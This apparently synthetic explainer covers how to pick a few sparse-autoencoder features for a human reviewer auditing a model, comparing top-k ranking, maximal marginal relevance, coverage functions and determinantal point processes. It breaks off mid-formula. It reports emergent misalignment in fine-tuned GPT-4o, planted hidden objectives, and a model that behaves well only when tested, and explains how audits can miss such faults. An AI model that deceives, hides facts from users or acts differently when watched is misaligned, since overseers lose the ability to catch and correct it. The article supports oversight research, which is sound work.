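# Choosing which few model features to show a human overseer with limited attention

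## Why a reviewer sees only a few of a model's features

Feature selection for human review is the problem of choosing which of an AI model's features to show a reviewer, the person who reads them and judges the model or its output. A feature is an internal or input-level element of the model, such as a direction in its activations, that someone can label and show to a person. The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Current tools list tens of thousands of features for one model, but a reviewer has time for only a handful. At one minute each, reviewing 65,536 features would take about 27 working weeks.

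The features that score as most important often repeat one another, so a reviewer who reads them may learn the same thing several times. A more varied selection avoids the repetition but can leave out an important feature.

### How a model comes to have a dictionary of features

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers first tried to interpret these numbers one at a time, neuron by neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this often fails because a single neuron may respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, the model gives each concept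 a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. If so, the natural unit to show a reviewer is a direction rather than a neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes the activations *h* and computes a strength *z* for each of the *m* entries in the dictionary. Most of these strengths are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction *v* by its strength and adds up the results (leaving out a constant term):

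ĥ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to make the following sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction ĥ is from the real activations. The second penalizes every active feature, with a weight set by α, so the SAE learns to represent each token with few features. Some designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers don't give the SAE a list of concepts to look for, but they do choose the length of the dictionary, *m*, so that length is not a finding about the model.

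Each atlas in Wu and Che's *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) is a dictionary of 65,536 features that covers four open language models at once. Wu and Che built the atlases so that auditors could reuse them when looking for unexpected behaviour in a new model. The models' activations have about 4,000 dimensions, so each dictionary has at least sixteen entries per dimension. A reviewer who looks at one output instead of the whole model still faces many features, because Wu and Che suggest settings at which 100 to 200 are active on every token.

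### Labels, and how far to trust them

A reviewer can't interpret a direction until it has a label. The usual method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. The next step is to test the summary by having a language model use it to predict whether the feature will be active on new passages. The atlas stores the results as records, each with a label, some example passages and a measure of how strongly each model supports the feature. One record covers requests about violence, suicide and explosives. Another covers cracking passwords and sabotaging systems, and others cover design professions and hybrid technologies. Wu and Che treat every label as a hypothesis that needs further checking.

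People can often tell what a feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without labels. They looked at five short excerpts, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the one that did not. They succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations. Scores varied widely by feature, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, did somewhat worse on the same task but ranked the features much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.85. The sample was 56 features from a very small model, and the only human subjects were the two researchers, so an ordinary reviewer might do worse.

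Labels also work well for features chosen because they have good labels. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read feature descriptions and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is closer to the best case than to the average.

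Plausibility is a weaker test than prediction. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether an automated system's interpretations of 40 features were plausible, without seeing the system's scores. They agreed with its verdicts on 38 and 37 of the features. But people find patterns easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators looked at the sentences that most activated a given direction. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the feature.

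A label can also describe a feature's known examples accurately even though the feature misses many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling the passages that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature became active on them. They used a dictionary of about a million features. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters confirmed that the features were at fault. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples. The problem was worse in larger dictionaries. If a "harmful requests" feature was inactive, a reviewer therefore cannot conclude that the text contained no harmful request.

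### Where redundancy comes from

A feature is redundant to the extent that a reviewer has already learned the same information from the other features shown. Some redundancy is duplication. Barez and colleagues note that several entries in a dictionary may encode the same or nearly the same concept. Researchers detect such entries by measuring the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and by checking which features tend to be active together.

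Splitting also adds to the number of features, though less obviously. As a dictionary grows, one broad feature may be replaced by several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Shi and colleagues report that in GPT-2, a small language model, a single two-valued attribute was spread over at least ten features, each active on its own small set of prompts and none with an obvious meaning.

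The narrow features may sometimes reflect finer distinctions inside the model, but the training objective can produce them even when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

Split features are also hard to catch automatically. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as dividing the inputs a broad feature covers among narrower features that barely overlap. It calls features that tend to be active together a feature family. A tool that measures similarity by how often features are active together would find the family but miss the split. For example, the comma and full-stop features are never active on the same token, but a reviewer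 who has read about one learns little from the other.

Absorption leaves gaps as well as overlaps, because a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role and the general feature is then inactive where it should be active. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 model, a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter. This happens because training penalizes feature activity. Suppose a token calls for both features at strength 1. Using both adds 2 to the penalty. If the direction for "short" already includes the direction for "begins with S", one active feature gives the same reconstruction and adds only 1. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as degrees of the same redundancy, with a single parameter measuring how far one concept leaks into other dictionary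 entries.

A new training run also yields a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 features and found more agreement, with an average feature having a close match in about 75% of the other runs. The two figures do not conflict, because the models and dictionary sizes differ. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features had little individual effect on the model's predictions, and that together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, which means that different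 runs had divided the same information into different features.

The amount of training data also affects which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in the 500-million-token run, as did 29% of those learned from 50 million. Looser matches could be misleading. One paired a feature labelled as medical vocabulary with a feature labelled as mathematical expressions and code.

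One safeguard is to pool features from several runs, so that what the reviewer can see does not depend on the accidents of one run. But pooling also adds near-copies of the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues had to remove close matches from their pool before they could build a new dictionary from it.

### The selection problem

A review budget is the number of features or explanations the reviewer will look at. Call it *B*. The task is to choose a set *S* of at most *B* features that most improves the reviewer's decision. To make "improves" precise, let θ stand for the true state of the model (safe to release, say, or not), let *a*(*S*) be the decision the reviewer makes after reading the features in *S*, and let *u*(*a*, θ) be how good a decision *a* turns out to be when the truth is θ. The value of a selection is its expected gain over showing nothing:

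V(S) = E[u(a(S), θ)] − E[u(a(∅), θ)]

and the problem is to find the *S* with the highest V(S) among all sets of *B* features or fewer.

Under this definition, V(S) is zero if the reviewer would make the same decision with or without the selection, however interesting the features are. The selection therefore matters only if it contains a critical feature, meaning one that would change the reviewer's decision if the reviewer saw and understood it. A critical feature with a vague label may not change the decision, because the reviewer may not understand it.

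No tool can compute V(S) directly, because that would require knowing how the reviewer will respond to each possible selection and how likely each fault is, which is what the review is meant to find out. There are also too many selections to try, since a dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 47 trillion different sets of three. In practice, a tool computes a relevance score, which ranks features by their importance to the question under review, and uses a similarity score between two features as a proxy for redundancy.

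Relevance can be scored in several ways. Wu and Che, for example, rank features by how much more active they are on transcripts that show a suspect behaviour than on ordinary ones. Another approach is to remove a feature and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a feature may have little effect because other features still carry the same concept. This redundancy can distort the ranking, since a concept the model relies on heavily could appear as several features with modest scores.

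### What search engines can and cannot teach

Search engines faced this problem first. Millions of pages may match a query, but the first screen holds about ten, and many of the best matches repeat one another, as when dozens of sites reprint the same news agency story. Queries can also be ambiguous. Someone who types "mercury" may want the planet, the metal or the Roman god, and ten good pages about the planet won't help a chemist looking for the metal. Since the 1990s, information retrieval researchers have worked on result lists that give up some relevance for more variety.

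A reviewer's concerns, the specific things that might be wrong with the model, correspond to the possible meanings of a search query. If the real fault is deception, ten features about flattery do little to help the reviewer, just as ten pages about the planet Mercury do little to help a chemist who searched for "mercury". The two problems are similar enough that the same formulas apply.

The comparison with a search engine fails once the searcher looks at the results. A chemist who sees nothing there about the metal she is studying adds a word to the query and searches again, losing only a few seconds. A reviewer who sees three features about flattery may not know that a feature about deception exists, and so has no reason to ask for it. The selection may be the only evidence the reviewer has. Search engines can also improve by recording what people click and how they rephrase their queries,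 whereas a reviewer's approval of a faulty model gives no sign at the time that anything went wrong.

Features also differ from web pages, which exist whether or not a search engine lists them and which a searcher can open and read. A feature is partly a product of the SAE that found it, and its label is a guess, so a reviewer has some reason to want a second feature that supports the same conclusion.

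### An example

The following case is invented. A company has fine-tuned an assistant, that is, trained an existing model further for a particular use, and a reviewer must decide whether to release it. Unless something in the selected features gives cause for alarm, the reviewer will approve the release. An interpretability tool has reduced the dictionary to seven candidates, which the letters A to G identify. (The review budget keeps its italic *B*.)

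| Feature | Label | Relevance score | Similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flattery | 0.90 | B (0.9), C (0.8) |
| B | Praise of the user's work | 0.85 | A (0.9), C (0.8) |
| D | Deception in fiction | 0.80 | E (0.9) |
| E | Concealing facts from the user | 0.75 | D (0.9) |
| C | Agreeing with opinions | 0.70 | A (0.8), B (0.8) |
| F | Legal boilerplate | 0.40 | none |
| G | Date formats | 0.35 | none |

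Any pair of features not listed in the last column has a similarity of 0.1. Features A, B and C all relate to the concern that the assistant tells users what they want to hear. The reviewer already expects some of this and would release the assistant anyway. Feature D is active when the assistant writes stories in which characters lie, which is harmless. Feature E is the critical feature, because a reviewer who saw and understood it would stop the release. The reviewer does not know in advance that E is critical, and the tool is not given this information.

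## Showing the highest-ranked features

The simplest way to choose features for a reviewer is top-k ranking. A tool scores each feature separately and shows the k features with the highest scores. This avoids the need for a similarity measure, which can miss the connection between split features, such as those for commas and full stops. Nobody has to decide how much relevance to give up for variety. The first three features are the same whether the list shows three or ten, so a reviewer can stop early or read on. Omissions are also easy to explain, because a feature is left out only when its score is too low.

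### The probability ranking principle

Top-k ranking also has a theoretical justification from information retrieval. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) examines when a search system should list documents in order of their probability of being relevant to the user. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* gives the main assumption, that one document's relevance does not depend on the other documents in the collection. If this independence holds, and the system estimates the probabilities as accurately as its data allow, no other order serves the user better.

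The proof is short when the goal is to return as many relevant items as possible. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that feature *i* is relevant to the review. The expected number of relevant features in a selection *S* is the sum of their probabilities:

E[number of relevant features in S] = Σ pᵢ, summed over the features i in S

For any k, swapping one of the top k features for a lower-ranked one replaces its probability with one that is no larger, so the sum can't increase. The sum is correct even if some features tend to be relevant together. The independence assumption matters because the sum gives each relevant feature the same credit, whatever the reviewer has already read.

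The same theory can set the length of the list. Suppose that missing a relevant feature is 99 times as bad as making the reviewer read an irrelevant one. The tool should then show every feature with more than a 1% probability of being relevant, because at 1% the expected loss from hiding a feature (0.01 × 99) equals the expected loss from showing it (0.99 × 1). If that list is longer than the reviewer will read, the tool should show only the highest-ranked features, up to that limit.

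Goldstein and Carbonell (1998), in *Summarization*, argue for the best-known alternative to top-k, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which lowers an item's score if it resembles items already picked. But they call pure relevance ranking "very appropriate" when relevant documents are few or when the user needs very high recall, meaning that the list must contain nearly all the relevant items. A release review seems to fit both descriptions, since critical features are probably rare and missing one is serious. However, rarity favours top-k only if the scores put the rare features near the top. High recall also usually takes a long list, so this argument for top-k is stronger for a reviewer who can read 100 features than for one who can read three.

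This method therefore depends on accurate scores. Van Rijsbergen calls it "extremely troublesome" to assume that a system can calculate the probability of relevance accurately, because the relevant documents have not been identified. Model audits have the same difficulty.

### How audits rank features now

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a ranking to explain a surprising fault. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had an SAE with 2.1 million features, and they reduced these to ten as follows:

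1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out the bad behaviour, and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens.
2. They ranked the features by how much this average had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000. Steering means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers.
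4. They tried 15 steering strengths for each of the 40, and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled the misalignment. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these features also reduced their misalignment.
5. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active and gave it a label.

The table shows the ten features' ranks from step 2. The last column shows their ranks when the researchers repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, as an auditor would have to if nobody had yet noticed the bad behaviour.

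| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

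A reviewer who read the nine features with the largest increases in activation would have seen none of the final ten. The feature with the tenth-largest increase was the toxic persona, which is active on the speech of morally questionable characters and had the strongest effect. Seeing all of the final ten would have meant reading 573 features, which would take more than nine hours at a minute each. Ranking by activation was therefore a good first filter but a poor final selection. Nobody knows how many important features it left out, because the researchers did not steer with the features below the top 1,000.

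The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, even though the researchers' test of the model's behaviour still showed no misalignment. A reviewer who saw the feature would have had a warning that was missing from the test results. But the feature ranked only tenth until the steering step moved it to first, and that step requires a test for the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew what the fault was, an automated grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was so narrow that the fault was likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

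The relevance score worked better in the atlas study. Wu and Che fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Qwen, each to promote a fictional dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's astronomy or bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each version, they fitted the atlas to the model's activations and subtracted what the atlas could reconstruct. They then trained a small SAE on the remainder and ranked its features by how much more active they were on transcripts with the planted objective. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three on each model.

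The same ranking rule did worse with other dictionaries. On Mistral, an ordinary SAE of the same size ranked its best feature for the planted objective 12th on average, and a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once to compare them, ranked its best ninth. A reviewer shown only three features would usually have missed it with either. Wu and Che did not run these other dictionaries on Qwen. They attribute these lower rankings to features for common wording and chat format, which compete for the top places in an ordinary dictionary but have already been subtracted in the atlas. The result is evidence that top-k can work when the reviewer sees very few features, if the candidates are good. However, it comes from planted faults, and the ranking needs transcripts in which the fault is already visible.

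Both of these studies let the auditor choose k. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) sets it automatically for a model that generates images. Given a named concept, such as "horses", it scores each feature by its share of total activation on parts of images that show the concept, minus its share on parts that show other concepts. A feature with 4% of the activation on horses and 1% on other concepts scores 0.03. ESSI then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the concept from only the k highest-scoring features. It chooses the smallest k, up to 64, for which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses every feature. If the full probe is right 90% of the time, the target is 85.5%.

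This stopping rule prevents the list from growing once more features would add little, and ESSI needs about 9,000 times less computation to choose features than SAeUron, an earlier method. But ESSI only considers lists that start at the top of the ranking. If the second feature duplicates the first, ESSI still has to include the second to reach the third. It also removed the unwanted object from fewer images than SAeUron did, 83% compared with 94%, when the strength of the edit was tuned on generated images. For a safety review, someone would also have to name the concern first. And a probe can use 64 features at once more easily than a person can.

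### What the scores measure

A feature can be more active on one set of texts than on another without affecting what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores these two properties separately. The input score measures how well a feature's activations match the words that its direction promotes, and the output score measures how well those words match the feature's effect on the generated text. Features with high output scores were much more effective for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

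A feature's statistical association with an outcome can be an even worse guide to its influence. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines the features with the largest coefficients, which are the ones most strongly associated with an outcome. At the median, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. They had the opposite sign from that effect in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, and 50% is chance. Much of each coefficient reflected variables that the score did not account for. For the same features, an attribution score, which estimates how much a feature contributes to an output, did predict the effect of steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, also turned to attribution after the persona study.

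Ranking features by steering could also introduce a bias towards features in crowded regions of the dictionary, which are likely to resemble one another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows that a crowded feature can make the model refuse a request at a much lower steering strength than an isolated one, because pushing the model along one direction also pushes it along similar directions nearby.

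Even a perfect measure of a feature's influence on the output would not measure its importance to the decision. Two of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o are labeled "miscellaneous fiction" and "first-person narrative". They have a real effect, but a reviewer would be unlikely to stop a release because of those labels. A low-ranked feature can also be important. If a feature rises by 10 on one token in a thousand, its average rises by only 0.01, so it ranks below a feature that rises by 0.02 on every token. The first could still be the critical feature if that one token begins a lie about something serious.

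Ranking features by how much their activity increased can also miss important decreases. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active after training on bad advice. Several related to helpful assistant personas and had a causal role in good behaviour. A ranking by increase puts such features at the bottom, although the loss of a safeguard may matter as much to a reviewer as the appearance of a fault.

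Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, described a similar difficulty in search. A system can rank documents by how relevant they are or by how likely they are to be relevant, and the two orders can differ. Similarly, a reviewer may be certain that a model flatters people and only suspect that it deceives them, yet care more about the deception. Robertson and Belkin concluded that neither order is adequate alone and that no single principle can replace both. The only general solution they saw was to explore how every possible ranking would affect the user, which is as impractical as computing V(S) for every selection.

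### Many relevant items, or at least one

Better scores would not remove every problem. According to Robertson, the main weakness of the probability ranking principle is that it treats each document independently. In *Less is More*, Chen and Karger (2006) developed this into the main objection to top-k, that trying to return many relevant documents can make a system less likely to return any.

Their example is a search for "Trojan horse", which may refer to malicious software or to the story of the Trojan War. Suppose the system can show two pages, and there is a 60% chance that the user wants the software and a 30% chance that they want the story (these percentages are invented). Two pages about software give an expected 1.2 relevant results, but only a 60% chance of at least one, because the pages are either both relevant or both irrelevant. One page on each subject gives an expected 0.9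 relevant results and a 90% chance of at least one. The probability ranking principle selects the two software pages.

Chen and Karger propose to maximise the chance of at least one relevant result directly. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so they build the list one document at a time. If *r₁* and *r₂* mean that the first and second documents are relevant, then

P(r₁ or r₂) = P(r₁) + P(r₂ | not r₁) × P(not r₁)

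Once the system has chosen the first document, only P(r₂ | not r₁) can still change. The system therefore picks the second document as if the first had turned out to be irrelevant, the third as if the first two had, and so on. If the page about software was no use, the user probably didn't want software, and the page about the Trojan War moves up. Pursuing this goal produces varied results without a separate penalty for similarity.

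They tested this on 249 search topics and a collection of about 528,000 documents. Ordinary ranking put at least one relevant document in the top ten for 197 topics, and their method did so for 208, a statistically significant difference. But the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 33% to 27%. They also tried the opposite goal, a list in which all ten documents are relevant. This raised the share of topics with a perfect list from 2% to 8%, but only 167 topics had any relevant document in the top ten.

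The objection is sound, but the gain was modest. Ordinary ranking already succeeded on nearly four topics in five, and the new method succeeded on a net total of only 11 more. A better relevance score can help more than adding variety. On 20 topics with labelled subtopics, Chen and Karger's method covered 32% of the subtopics in its top ten, compared with 23% for their own relevance ranking. An earlier team's relevance ranking, which used a better statistical model of the text, covered 46%, and adding variety did not noticeably improve that team's results. Similarly, in the atlas result, a better dictionary moved the planted feature from about 12th place to first under the same ranking rule.

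For a reviewer who can look at very few features, however, the objection is hard to avoid. If one critical feature is enough to stop a release, a good chance of seeing at least one is more useful than a high expected number of relevant features. A reviewer who wants several features to support a conclusion has a different goal. A score that overrates flattery will probably overrate every feature related to flattery, so its mistakes will appear close together on the list.

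### The example with budgets of three and four

In the invented case of the fine-tuned assistant, the features rank A, B, D, E, C, F, G by relevance score. With a review budget of three, top-k shows A (flattery), B (praise of the user's work) and D (deception in fiction). Their scores total 2.55, the highest of any three features. The reviewer learns from both A and B that the assistant flatters people, and from D that it can write about liars. The reviewer then approves the release, so the selection has a value of zero.

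With a budget of four, the list also contains E (concealing facts from the user), and the reviewer stops the release. E misses the shorter list by only 0.05, so a small error in the score of D or E could change the outcome. Because top-k ignores similarity, B takes a place on the shorter list that would otherwise have gone to E, even though B has a similarity of 0.9 to A. But D and E are just as similar to each other, and the reviewer with a budget of four sees both for the same reason.

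## Showing features that differ from one another

A tool can reduce repetition by scoring a feature lower when it resembles features already on the list. Goldstein and Carbonell argue for this approach with the example of a reporter or student researching airline disasters, whose careful query returns 100 documents. The first, about the crash of TWA Flight 800 near Long Island, is very useful. The next thirty or so are about the same crash. All are relevant, but each adds less than the one before, and the searcher may give up before reaching a second disaster.

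More accurate relevance scores would not fix this list, because every document on it is highly relevant. A reviewer has even less room for repetition than this searcher. If the reviewer can look at only three features, one repeated feature takes up a third of the list.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Goldstein and Carbonell wanted to rank documents by how much new and relevant information each one adds, but they knew of no way to measure this directly. As an approximation, they measured relevance and novelty separately and combined the two. Their rule, MMR, picks items one at a time. At each step it picks the candidate *i* with the highest value of

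λ × rel(i) − (1 − λ) × max sim(i, j), with the maximum over the items j already picked

Here rel(*i*) is the candidate's relevance score and sim(*i*, *j*) is its similarity to an item *j* already on the list. Only the closest match counts because the formula takes the maximum similarity, so a near-copy of one listed item gets the full penalty even if it is unlike all the others. The trade-off weight λ runs from 0, where only dissimilarity counts, to 1, where the penalty disappears and MMR gives the same list as top-k. The first pick is normally the most relevant item, since there is nothing on the list to repeat.

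Goldstein and Carbonell show the effect on 20 news articles about Brazil's foreign debt. Two of the articles were duplicates, ranked eighth and ninth by relevance. At λ = 0.7, one copy moved up to sixth and the other fell to 19th. An article that they considered novel but still relevant rose from last place to 16th at λ = 0.7 and to ninth at λ = 0.3.

Carbonell and Goldstein advise searchers to start with λ, the weight given to relevance over variety, at about 0.3 to see what is available. Searchers should then rewrite the query and raise λ to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important part. A reviewer who receives one fixed list can't take the second step. An interactive audit tool could allow it by showing a few varied features first and then more features like any that looked suspicious.

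MMR is still widely used. *MUSS* (2025) calls it one of the most popular ways to balance relevance and diversity, and *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering* (2026) uses it as a baseline. The 2026 study tried λ at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and reported the best result, which was possible because its questions had known answers. Someone reviewing a new model doesn't have known answers to tune against. An auditor could tune λ on models with planted faults, but the best value for finding a planted dessert advertisement might be wrong for finding a real deception.

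### The example with a budget of two

Suppose the reviewer of the fine-tuned assistant can read only two features, and someone has already removed D (deception in fiction) from the candidates because it is harmless. Top-k shows A (flattery) and B (praise of the user's work), and the reviewer approves the release.

MMR with λ = 0.5 also starts with A. It then scores the remaining candidates as follows:

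| Candidate | 0.5 × relevance | 0.5 × similarity to A | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: Concealing facts from the user | 0.375 | 0.050 | 0.325 |
| F: Legal boilerplate | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| G: Date formats | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| B: Praise of the user's work | 0.425 | 0.450 | −0.025 |
| C: Agreeing with opinions | 0.350 | 0.400 | −0.050 |

MMR picks E, and the reviewer stops the release. E beats B at any λ below about 0.89, so the result doesn't require a finely tuned λ. But it does require removing D from the pool. With D included and a budget of three, MMR at λ = 0.5 would show A, D and F.

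The result also depends on how the two scores are scaled. Relevance and similarity both run from 0 to 1 in this example, but many relevance scores, such as the rise in a feature's average activation, have no upper limit. If the tool multiplied every relevance score by 100 and left λ at 0.5, B would score 42.05 and E 37.45, and the list would be A and B again. The tool therefore has to put both scores on comparable scales before a setting such as λ = 0.5 means much.

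### Giving a value to the whole set

MMR scores each new item but never gives the finished list a value of its own. Another approach is to define the value of a set and then look for the best set. The simplest such value is weighted coverage, the total weight of the components that appear at least once:

c(S) = Σ wⱼ, summed over the components j that appear in at least one item in S

A second item with the same components adds nothing, so this rule avoids repetition without a penalty or a λ.

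*Gap Detection* (2026) describes a graded version, in which each component counts according to its best match in the set:

F(S) = Σ wⱼ × max sim(i, j), with the maximum over the items i in S

In the example, let each of the six candidates also be a component, weighted by its relevance score. Feature A alone has a value of 2.375. Adding B raises the value by only 0.085, because A already covers most of B. Adding C raises it by 0.14, F by 0.36 and E by 0.675, so E is again the best addition.

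This version has a drawback for SAE features. A scores well partly because it also represents B and C. If the SAE had split flattery into ten features instead of three, flattery would carry even more weight, although the model would be the same. A tool that uses this formula should therefore group close matches before assigning weights.

Both coverage formulas have a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. An item adds at least as much to a small set as it adds to a larger set that contains the small one. If *S* is part of *T*, and *v* is an item outside *T*, then

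f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) illustrates diminishing returns with coffee and tea, since someone who has just had tea has less need of coffee. Milk and coffee don't follow this rule, because milk is worth more to someone who has coffee. Features can also complement each other. A feature for recognising safety tests and a feature for following rules may each look harmless, but together they suggest a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. A coverage score doesn't include the extra value of showing both.

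Submodularity makes it practical to search for a good set. Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally intractable in general, but a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee also requires the function to be monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers the function's value.

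The proof in *Gap Detection* is short. Suppose the best set has *K* items. Adding all of them to the current set would close the whole gap between its value and the best value. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/*K* of the gap or more when added alone. The greedy algorithm picks an item that does at least as well, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*K* of the gap. After *K* steps the remaining share is at most

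(1 − 1/K)ᴷ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

With a budget of three, the greedy algorithm misses at most 8/27 of the best possible value, so it gets at least 70%. According to *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011), no efficient algorithm can improve on the general guarantee unless P = NP. A tool that picks three features from seven candidates can try all 35 sets, so it doesn't have to rely on the guarantee. With 1,000 candidates, there are about 166 million sets of three, and the greedy algorithm becomes useful.

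MMR does not have this guarantee because it is not monotone. Adding an item can lower the total, as B's negative score showed. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, avoid this problem by rewarding variety instead of penalizing repetition. One way to do so is to sort the features into groups, add up the relevance in each group, and sum the square roots of those totals. A and B are in the same group, so together they score √1.75, or 1.32. A and E are in different groups, so they score √0.90 + √0.75, or 1.81. A second feature from the same group adds less than it would in a new group, but it never lowers the total, so the function is monotone and the guarantee holds.

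Penalties can weaken the guarantee considerably. In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) explain a model with a short set of if–then rules, and their objective penalizes rules that apply to the same case. This objective is submodular but not monotone, and with three limits on the size of the rule set, the best guarantee they could give was about one-fifth of the optimum. *Gap Detection* adds that multiplying coverage by an average quality score can destroy both submodularity and monotonicity. A tool that multiplied coverage by average relevance would run the same risk.

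Even the full guarantee applies only to the coverage formula, so getting 63% of the best coverage does not mean a 63% chance of showing the critical feature. If the critical feature carries 5% of the total weight, a selection can leave it out and still cover 95%.

### Determinants and portfolios

A determinantal point process (DPP) also scores whole sets. Physicists developed it to describe particles that repel one another, and Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, used it to choose sentences for news summaries. It gives each possible set a probability:

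P(S) ∝ (product of qᵢ² over the items i in S) × det(Sim)

Here *qᵢ* is the quality of item *i*, which a tool could measure by relevance, and Sim is the table of similarities between the items in the set. For two items with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². In the example, the pair A and B scores 0.90² × 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.11. The pair A and E scores 0.45, so the DPP is four times as likely to select it.

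Geometrically, the formula treats each item as an arrow whose length is its quality, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The score is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span, which is small when arrows nearly line up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* that this accounts for relationships across the whole set, while basic MMR compares items only in pairs. For example, if two directions are perpendicular and a third lies halfway between them, the third has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each of the others, so MMR may still pick it. A DPP gives the three together a probability of zero because the third is a mixture of the other two.

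Finding the most probable set is also intractable, and the guarantee for greedy search does not generally apply because adding an item can lower the score. Kulesza and Taskar used greedy search anyway and found that it worked well in practice.

A different justification for variety comes from finance. In *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval* (2009), Wang and Zhu treat a list of results like a portfolio of shares. An investor who buys only bank shares may lose everything in a banking crisis, and a system that shows only one kind of document may fail completely if it has misjudged the query. Wang and Zhu therefore choose the list that maximizes

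E[R] − b × Var(R)

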